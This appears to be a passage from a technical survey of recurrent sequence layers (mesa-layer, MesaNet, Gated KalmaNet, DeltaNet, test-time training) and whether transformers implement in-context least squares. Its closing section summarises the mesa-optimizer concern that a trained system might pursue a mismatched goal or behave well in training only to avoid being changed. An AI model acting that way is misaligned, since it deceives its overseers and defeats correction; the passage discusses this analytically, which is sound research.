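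Atlas, a 2025 successor to Titans, changes which pairs count. Its objective covers a sliding window of the last c pairs. For a matrix, one gradient step on this objective would be

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + η Σ_{t−c<i≤t} (v_i − Φ_{t-1} k_i) k_i^T

A window of one pair gives the delta rule. With a longer window, the layer can repair the damage a new write does to an older pair, as long as that pair is still in the window. For a window of c pairs, the layer has to store the last c keys and values and compute c gradients per token.

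Loo and colleagues propose a faster way to train networks like TTT-MLP. They start with a guess at the gradients for the whole sequence, compute the fast weights that would follow, and use those weights to improve the guess. Two rounds of this matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's block approximation and ran 32 times faster on texts of 4,096 tokens. A full model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times faster. They report that their models have lower perplexity and better recall than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. This is evidence that the more flexible function helps, because the layer still takes only one gradient step per token.

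### Gated KalmaNet

Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Gated KalmaNet*, return to a matrix and to the full objective, with fading weights. Like MesaNet, which uses conjugate gradient, their layer computes the corrected query by iteration. It stores a weighted K_t K_t^T and a weighted V_t K_t^T, and solves

(K_t K_t^T + (1/λ_t) I) x_t = q_t

by Chebyshev iteration. The output is V_t K_t^T x_t.

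The main novelty is the penalty, 1/λ_t, which Peng and colleagues set to a constant a times the overall size of K_t K_t^T. This keeps the condition number below (a + 1)/a, or 51 when a = 0.02, however long the sequence is. The bound matters because large models do most of their arithmetic in a 16-bit format with a relative rounding error of about 0.007, and an ill-conditioned problem magnifies such errors.

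Peng and colleagues argue that MesaNet has no such protection. Its penalty has a fixed lower limit of 0.25, and its developers reported condition numbers as high as 500. Multiplying 500 by the rounding error gives a worst-case error of 3.5, larger than the quantities involved. Peng and colleagues also say that they could not train MesaNet with its public code in various settings without numerical failures. In a test with five layers, gradients computed through conjugate gradient differed from the exact ones by nearly 100 per cent, and those computed through Chebyshev iteration by about one part in a million. However, 3.5 is only a bound, and MesaNet's developers did train language models with their method.

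Gated KalmaNet also mixes the solved query with the original one, in proportions the model computes from the token. The layer solves the regression when it uses only the solved query, and it is gated linear attention when it uses only the original.

### Recursive least squares without the parallel problem

Two papers from October 2026 reuse the original mesa-layer's recursion in settings where computing it step by step adds little overhead. Morrill and Zemel's DeltaNet-PC uses it in a network trained by predictive coding, an alternative to backpropagation that updates weights from local errors, with the aim of training without storing activations for the whole sequence. The memory recalled sequences perfectly up to a length equal to the number of key dimensions, and its accuracy fell gradually beyond that. Morrill and Zemel claim no accuracy advantage over mainstream models, which they say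 solve these recall tasks easily.

The other paper, *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), applies the method across layers instead of time. A standard transformer adds each layer's output to a running vector, and later layers receive only the sum. *Depth Memory* adds a matrix that stores each layer's output under its own key, so that later layers can retrieve it. The matrix is reset for every token and is computed by solving a regularised least-squares problem over the layers so far, with learned forgetting factors.

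Layers already have to run in order, so the recursion doesn't reduce parallelism. Forgetting also carries much less risk of instability than in the mesa-layer, because the recursion runs over so few steps. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the unused directions of R_t grow about 160-fold over 48 layers, compared with 38,000-fold over 100 tokens. González-Martínez and colleagues report lower perplexity than a standard transformer and two other recent ways of connecting layers, at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy on standard benchmarks was competitive. These comparisons test the whole design, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from solving least squares.

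### The rules side by side

In the table, e is the error v − Φk on the new pair, d is the number of components in a key or value, n is the number of iterations, and P is the number of weights in a small network. R is the inverse matrix from the mesa-layer, and B rescales each key component. The last two columns give the computation, without constant factors, and the memory of one head.

| Layer | Objective and solver | Update or output | Numbers stored | Operations per token |
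|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | all pairs equally; one gradient step from zero | Φ + v k^T | d² | d² |
| Mamba2 | all pairs, fading; one gradient step from zero | γΦ + v k^T | d² | d² |
| DeltaNet | latest pair; one gradient step | Φ + β e k^T | d² | d² |
| Gated DeltaNet | latest pair, with weight decay; one gradient step | γΦ(I − β k k^T) + β v k^T | d² | d² |
| Longhorn | latest pair; exact, with a penalty on change | Φ + δ/(1 + δ k·k) e k^T | d² | d² |
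| Preconditioned DeltaNet | all pairs through the diagonal; one rescaled step | Φ + β e (Bk)^T | d² + d | d² |
| Mesa-layer, DeltaNet-PC | all pairs equally; exact | Φ + e k^T R | 2d² | d² |
| MesaNet, Gated KalmaNet | all pairs, fading; n iterations | V K^T x, with x close to Rq | 2d² | n d² |
| TTT-MLP | latest pair; gradient step on a network | Φ − η∇ℓ | P | P |
| Titans | latest pair; gradient step with momentum and decay | γΦ + M | 2P | P |
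| Atlas | last c pairs; gradient steps on a network | Φ − η Σ∇ℓ | at least P + 2cd | cP |

The mesa-layer looks efficient in this table because the table counts operations without showing whether they can run in parallel. Its d² operations have to wait for the previous token, while most of the n d² operations in Gated KalmaNet can run in parallel.

### Does a better solution give a better language model?

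Tumma and colleagues come closest to comparing models that differ only in how well they solve the inner problem. They changed the recurrence in three existing models and kept the data, training settings and rest of the architecture the same. The smaller models had about 340 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens. Each table cell gives the result without the preconditioner, then with it.

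| Base model | WikiText perplexity | Eight reasoning benchmarks, % | Five retrieval tests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340M | 29.04, 29.05 | 47.4, 48.0 | 22.6, 23.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340M | 27.08, 26.86 | 48.9, 50.0 | 24.8, 26.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 340M | 26.18, 25.98 | 49.1, 49.9 | 25.9, 26.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1B | 18.05, 18.01 | 55.4, 56.4 | 33.9, 35.0 |
| Kimi Delta Attention, 1B | 17.95, 17.82 | 55.4, 56.6 | 34.6, 34.9 |

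All ten averages improved, which is unlikely to be chance, but the gains are small. Perplexity on WikiText hardly changed. More than half of the reasoning gain for the larger Gated DeltaNet came from one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, on which no model scored much above 60 per cent. Both larger models got worse on one of the retrieval tests. The preconditioner also slowed training by about 10 per cent, although training was still more than 20 per cent faster than with MesaNet.

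It is also unclear whether curvature produced the gains. In DeltaNet with keys of length 1, each write removes a fraction β_t of the old content along the key. With a separate write key, that fraction also depends on the write key's angle and length, so the model has more freedom in how it writes. A layer that learned its write key directly, without tracking K_t K_t^T, might do as well. Tumma and colleagues suggest such a layer as future work to improve speed, and it would also be a useful control.

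Gated KalmaNet solves the problem far more accurately. Peng and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them on ten short-context benchmarks. Gated KalmaNet averaged 58.9 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 57.0, Mamba2 55.9 and a softmax transformer 63.9. On one test of extracting facts from documents, Gated KalmaNet scored 12.9 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 8.3 and the transformer 58.5. After further training on long documents, the models answered questions about texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Gated KalmaNet scored at least 10 per cent higher, in relative terms, than all the other recurrent models.

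The comparison is reasonably fair. All the models had the same data and training schedule, and Gated DeltaNet's matrix is twice as wide by default, so it stores as many numbers as Gated KalmaNet's two matrices. But Gated KalmaNet also has the mixed query, so the solver is not the only difference. Plain DeltaNet's average of 51.3 is low partly because it scored 43.9 on a science test where Gated DeltaNet scored 80.6, which looks more like a failed run than a weakness of the rule. Gated KalmaNet's advantage over Gated DeltaNet also depends on scale. The two were level at 440 million parameters (42.7 and 42.8), and Gated KalmaNet led by 0.8 points at 1 billion.

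Forgetting made a much larger difference than the solver. A version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Gated KalmaNet trained without fading weights averaged 50.5, a loss of more than 8 points, and scored well below Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, which take one gradient step but can forget. The original mesa-layer had the same problem with text, as did equal-weight least squares in Wang and colleagues' test. An accurate solution to an objective that weights all pairs equally evidently works less well than a rough solution to one that gives recent pairs more weight.

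Training can also reduce the need for a better solver by producing keys that overlap less. This may be why the solver makes a large difference in the worked examples, where the keys are fixed, but a small one in trained models. The evidence supports a modest benefit from solving the inner problem better once the layer can forget. All of it comes from researchers testing their own layers. The main results of Tumma and colleagues don't include a MesaNet trained alongside the other models, and neither do those of Peng and colleagues.

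### Do the layers really memorise?

The framework assumes that the layers work by memorising pairs and retrieving them. Wang and colleagues justify this partly by the strong correlation between a model's ability to recall associations and its performance as a language model. They also point to the short convolution, a component of most recurrent language models that mixes each token's key with those of the few tokens before it. The convolution performs token binding, and removing it severely harms the models.

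The training loss does not require the matrix to return v_t for k_t. Suppose the additive rule took its gradient step in the direction that increases the inner error. The layer would then store −v_t k_t^T for every pair, and reading at a key would return the value with the wrong sign. The learned matrix after the layer could flip the signs back, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. Minimising an inner error is therefore one way to describe linear attention, but it cannot be the reason linear attention works.

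The same argument fails for the delta rule, because each write depends on an earlier read. A step uphill gives

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} (I + β_t k_t k_t^T) − β_t v_t k_t^T

With β = 1 and keys of length 1, every repeat of a key doubles the old content instead of removing it. No later matrix can undo that, so the error correction in DeltaNet and the mesa-layer matters.

Test-time training layers with large blocks are a less clear case. Suppose the small network is f(k) = C φ(k), where φ is the hidden layer and only C changes during use. Within the first block, every gradient uses the initial weights C_0, so after t tokens

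C_t = C_0 + η Σ_{i≤t} (v_i − C_0 φ(k_i)) φ(k_i)^T

Each term depends only on its own token, so the tokens in a block never correct one another's errors. The update is linear attention with feature map φ and values v_i − C_0 φ(k_i). Some layers of this type use blocks of thousands of tokens, so a whole article could fit in one block. The equations of Loo and colleagues show that the hidden layers have a similar form, since each one changes by the gated additive rule given the gradients.

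This reduces only part of test-time training to linear attention. When the hidden layer changes too, it alters the features of the query, and the output is no longer a plain weighted sum of values. Later blocks start from weights that earlier blocks have changed, so errors get corrected from block to block. When the layer updates at every token, the gradients depend on what it has already stored.

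On synthetic recall tests, which require exact retrieval of random items, Gated KalmaNet was competitive with the other recurrent models at 4,000 tokens but fell behind on longer texts. It led at answering questions from real documents. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the memorisation account, in which better storage explains the model's success and should help most on the synthetic tests. Peng and colleagues suggest that the slow weights learn which information in natural text is worth keeping, which doesn't help when the items are random.

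Another possible explanation is the objective itself. In one of these tests, the same few words of filler repeat thousands of times and the fact to remember appears once. Least squares counts every repetition, so when the memory is full, it fits the filler closely and the rare fact less accurately. A layer can therefore reach a very low inner error and still lose the one pair needed to answer a later question.

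## Whether the mesa-layer tells us what ordinary transformers do

Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer partly to test their account of ordinary transformers. But a language model with this layer can do well or badly for reasons unrelated to that account, so testing it also requires direct evidence from pretrained language models.

### The argument from performance

The argument has two premises and a prediction:

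1. Ordinary transformers fit a least-squares model to their context, approximately and over several layers.
2. A layer that computes this fit exactly does the same job better.
3. Putting such a layer into a transformer should therefore improve its predictions.

The prediction held for the dynamical systems, where a two-layer hybrid slightly outperformed seven softmax layers, but not for text, where the mesa-layer at best matched softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that their language results were "not sufficient" to show that standard transformers contain mesa-optimizers. They still took the layer's high performance as a sign that they might, and called for more reverse-engineering.

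Even this weaker conclusion requires a reason to expect the mesa-layer to perform worse if the first premise were false. The mesa-layer has less interference than linear attention and stores more numbers, and both should help a language model regardless of what ordinary transformers compute. DeltaNet also beats linear attention, and Kimi Linear scored higher than a softmax-only model on MMLU-Pro, but neither result is evidence that ordinary transformers use the delta rule.

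A poor result would be just as hard to interpret. The original mesa-layer did badly in a larger language model, apparently because it lacked forget gates. MesaNet, which has these gates, roughly matched a transformer's average perplexity at 1 billion parameters. The improvement came from changes to the layer, so it is not new evidence about ordinary transformers.

The second premise also assumes that the replaced layer did nothing else useful. A softmax layer might contribute to a least-squares fit in some heads and look up exact matches in others. Replacing it with a mesa-layer would then improve the fit but damage the lookup. Adding mesa-layer heads alongside the softmax heads would be a fairer test, though any gain could still come from better memory.

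### Results that would tell the accounts apart

MesaNet allows a more controlled comparison, because with no solver iterations it becomes gated linear attention. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues trained both versions with the same surrounding architecture and data, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Perplexity on WikiText was 11.77 for gated linear attention and 11.49 for MesaNet with 30 iterations. Their average scores on tests of recalling facts from the context were 39.6 and 41.8 per cent. A softmax transformer scored 52.3 per cent on the same tests, but 40.8 per cent when its attention was limited to the last 1,024 tokens, half the training length. Most of its lead over MesaNet therefore seems to depend on access to distant tokens.

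MesaNet also had a lower loss than the transformer early in a text, until somewhere past the 512th token, and a higher loss after that. If the transformer were only approximating MesaNet's computation, we would not expect it to overtake MesaNet as the context grows. However, the transformer might be using least squares to fit a larger set of features than MesaNet's matrices can hold. The result is therefore evidence against the transformer computing a least-squares fit of MesaNet's size, but not against it using least squares in general.

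A more specific test would measure how each example in the context affects the prediction. Take the two overlapping keys from the worked example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with values v_1 and v_2, and read at the query (0, 1):

| Method | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | −0.75 v_1 + 1.25 v_2 |
| Linear attention | 0.8 v_2 |
| Softmax attention | 0.36 v_1 + 0.64 v_2 |

Raising v_1 lowers the least-squares prediction, leaves that of linear attention unchanged and raises that of softmax attention. Least squares gives v_1 a negative weight to subtract the overlap between the second key and the first. An experimenter could give a language model numerical examples with this structure, change one of them and measure how the prediction moves. If it moved in the opposite direction to the change, that would rule out simple retrieval by similarity. But it would not identify the algorithm,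 because several softmax layers together can also produce negative effects.

Researchers would have to intervene inside a pretrained model to identify the algorithm. They could train a mesa-layer to reproduce the combined output of several consecutive layers, then do the same with gated linear attention that has as much memory. If the mesa-layer consistently reproduced the output more accurately, memory size could not explain the difference. This would be much better evidence than the perplexity of a new model, because the layers being studied would come from ordinary pretraining.

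### Evidence from pretrained language models

Damai Dai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that language models learn in context by a kind of implicit fine-tuning. According to *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023), they based this claim on a duality between attention and linear layers trained by gradient descent. The duality is closely related to the identity behind the dual form, in which a trained linear layer is equivalent to attention over its training examples. But the values stored in gradient descent are error signals, while attention can store any values, so the algebra does not show that the values in a language model correct any error.

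Shen and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it perform gradient descent on the examples in its context. The second is that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, and that the resulting model performs gradient descent in this way for any well-defined task. The constructions and the experiments on explicit regression support only the first claim, because those models were either built by hand or trained on the same kind of task they were tested on.

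Shen and colleagues also looked for signs of the construction in real weights. For a model with LLaMA's 4,096-component token vectors, the 2022 version of the construction would set more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero. The trained matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against the construction, because a model could store the same information in rotated coordinates, which would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. They also found that GPT-J's ability to classify news articles from examples hardly changed over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing. This does not exclude gradient descent either, because many different weights can compute the same function.

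Shen and colleagues' argument about the order of examples is stronger. Batch gradient descent sums the gradients of its examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples one at a time. This counts against plain batch gradient descent and against least squares that weights all pairs equally. But a forget gate makes least squares sensitive to order too. With γ = 0.5, a mesa-layer that stores 1 and then 3 under the same key returns 2.33, but 1.67 if the order is reversed. Token binding has a similar effect, since the order determines which neighbouring items form pairs.

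Shen and colleagues' main experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using one, two, four or eight examples from each of four text classification datasets. They either put the examples in LLaMA's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them for 200 passes, then compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. In most settings, in-context learning was more accurate and improved faster as they added examples. The most probable tokens also differed much more between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. With eight examples, fine-tuned models got 36 to 49 per cent of the answers right, depending on the dataset. They needed 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

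These numbers make it hard to maintain that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. The comparison of probable tokens is less convincing, because models fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates or numbers of passes also mostly had little overlap with one another.

The experiment is also an indirect test of the least-squares hypothesis, because fine-tuning changes the language model's own weights, whereas von Oswald and colleagues propose that a transformer fits a small linear model that exists only in its activations. To test something closer to that proposal, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, either deep in the network or in the middle. The results again differed from in-context learning, but they had to guess where the linear model might be and acknowledged that they could not search every part of the network.

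A language model may use the examples in its prompt to recognise a task it already knows, then rely on prior knowledge to do it. This would explain why eight examples are enough in a prompt but too few for fine-tuning. The same model could both recognise tasks and fit the examples, and a classification task with familiar labels favours recognition. The synthetic experiments used random linear maps, which leave little to recognise.

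### When gradient descent is only a description

More recent work shows how easily one can describe a computation as gradient descent. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The context then has the same effect on the network's output as adding

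ΔW = W (a_C − a) a^T / (a·a)

to W and leaving the context out. For example, suppose W = (2, 4), a = (1, 0) and a_C = (1, 0.5). With the context, the first matrix returns 4 instead of 2. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new matrix (4, 4) also returns 4 when applied to a.

If we add the context one token at a time, ΔW changes at each step, and Dherin and colleagues write these changes as gradient descent. They acknowledge that we can write any sequence of additive changes this way by choosing a suitable linear loss at each step. The equivalence holds even for an untrained network, and for recurrent layers in place of attention, so it can't show that a transformer has learned to optimise anything. ΔW also depends on the current token, so in general no single fast-weight matrix represents the context for every query.

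Their experiments went beyond the algebra, but used transformers trained on linear regression. The weight changes implied by the context reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. This fits the earlier findings on regression but leaves the question about language models open.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested whether layers with a built-in inner objective depend on minimising it. They mainly studied LaCT, a test-time training layer whose fast weights form a small network. They trained language models from scratch with the sign of every inner gradient reversed, so that each update increased the inner loss. Perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Replacing the query with the key also made little difference (perplexity 16.18), although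 a memory should need a separate query to choose what to retrieve.

Adding inner steps to a trained model lowered the inner loss but made the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, because the rest of the network had learned to work with a fixed number of steps. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the inner objective than the reversed gradients are. When they simplified the layer in stages, updating only the last layer of the small network gave the best perplexity, 15.93, while reducing the mechanism fully to linear attention gave 16.80.

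LaCT uses the dot-product loss of the additive rule, and later layers can undo a change in that loss's sign. The mesa-layer minimises a squared error, which has no maximum, so there is no reversed version to train. Liu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that the mesa-layer's objective is irrelevant. But they show that a language model can perform well while its layers move away from their stated objective, so good performance is even weaker evidence of how a model works.

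### Is the layer easier to interpret?

Von Oswald and colleagues also argue that a mesa-layer is easier to interpret than the chain of layers it could replace. Its keys are the inputs of a regression, its values are the targets, and its queries are the test inputs. We know exactly what the layer does with them, whereas researchers needed probes and curve comparisons to detect the same computation in an ordinary transformer, and some doubt remained.

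This advantage applies only to the solver. Training still determines what the keys and values represent, so we know that a head is fitting a regression but not what it is predicting or from what. Inspecting single components of a key doesn't help much, because they have no meaning of their own. If we rotate all the keys and queries of a mesa-layer in the same way, its outputs stay exactly the same.

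The mesa-layer does let us measure how well a head fits its own key-value pairs and how much each earlier token contributes to its output, although ordinary attention weights also give a token's contribution. Queries are also easier to relate to keys than in LaCT, because a mesa-layer returns zero for any query orthogonal to all its keys. In a LaCT model that generates new views of a scene, Liu and colleagues found that queries and keys had very different distributions.

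Researchers inspecting trained models have so far learned more about how the mesa-layer solves its regressions than about what the regressions mean. In the small language models of 2023, heads in the first softmax layer attended mainly to tokens at or near the current position, so the later mesa-layers probably received keys and values that combined several neighbouring tokens. In MesaNet, one or two heads in most layers had regression problems that became more ill-conditioned as the text grew longer, while the other heads' problems stayed easy to solve. The heads that needed many solver iterations often forgot almost nothing. This suggests that some heads serve as long-term memory and others as short-term memory, but it does not show what either kind stores.

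### What "mesa-optimizer" means

Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Training selects this mesa-objective only indirectly, through the model's behaviour, so it may differ from the training objective. They worried that a capable system could pursue the wrong goal in new situations, or behave well during training only to avoid being changed.

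Von Oswald and colleagues use the word more narrowly. The search is over the entries of a matrix, and the objective is a squared error on pairs from the current sequence. The resulting matrix lasts for one sequence and affects only the model's predictions. Nothing in this objective refers to the world outside the sequence or gives the model a reason to avoid being changed.

Despite its name, the mesa-layer fits the 2019 definition even less well than the procedure that researchers believe they found in ordinary transformers does, because the layer's designers built in the optimizer. *MesaNet* likewise says that training discovers the objectives, through the keys and values, but not the optimizers.

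Von Oswald and colleagues consider their finding relevant to the 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues because it provides a toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs, but they say more work is needed outside their controlled setting. If they are right about the mechanism, training on prediction alone can produce an optimization procedure that nobody designed, which the 2019 work considered possible.

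The experiments include a harmless mismatch between objectives, in which an inner objective that served the training task well was wrong for a new one. Binding every pair of neighbouring items was right for the dynamical systems used in training, but it led the transformers to fit meaningless pairs when they received separate regression examples.

There is also a good case that the finding has little bearing on the concern. Predicting the synthetic sequences well requires estimating an unknown linear map, so finding an estimator in the model is weak evidence about whether training would produce a system that plans towards goals in the world. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the same computation is a form of Bayesian inference, which finds the most probable map given the data and a prior. It is less natural to say that a model described this way has an objective of its own.

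The toy model is most useful for studying how training selects an inner objective and how that objective fails on unfamiliar data. It is much less useful for studying deception or long-term planning, which a least-squares fit cannot exhibit. Even with an optimizer built into one layer, training could still produce a different search procedure in the rest of the network.
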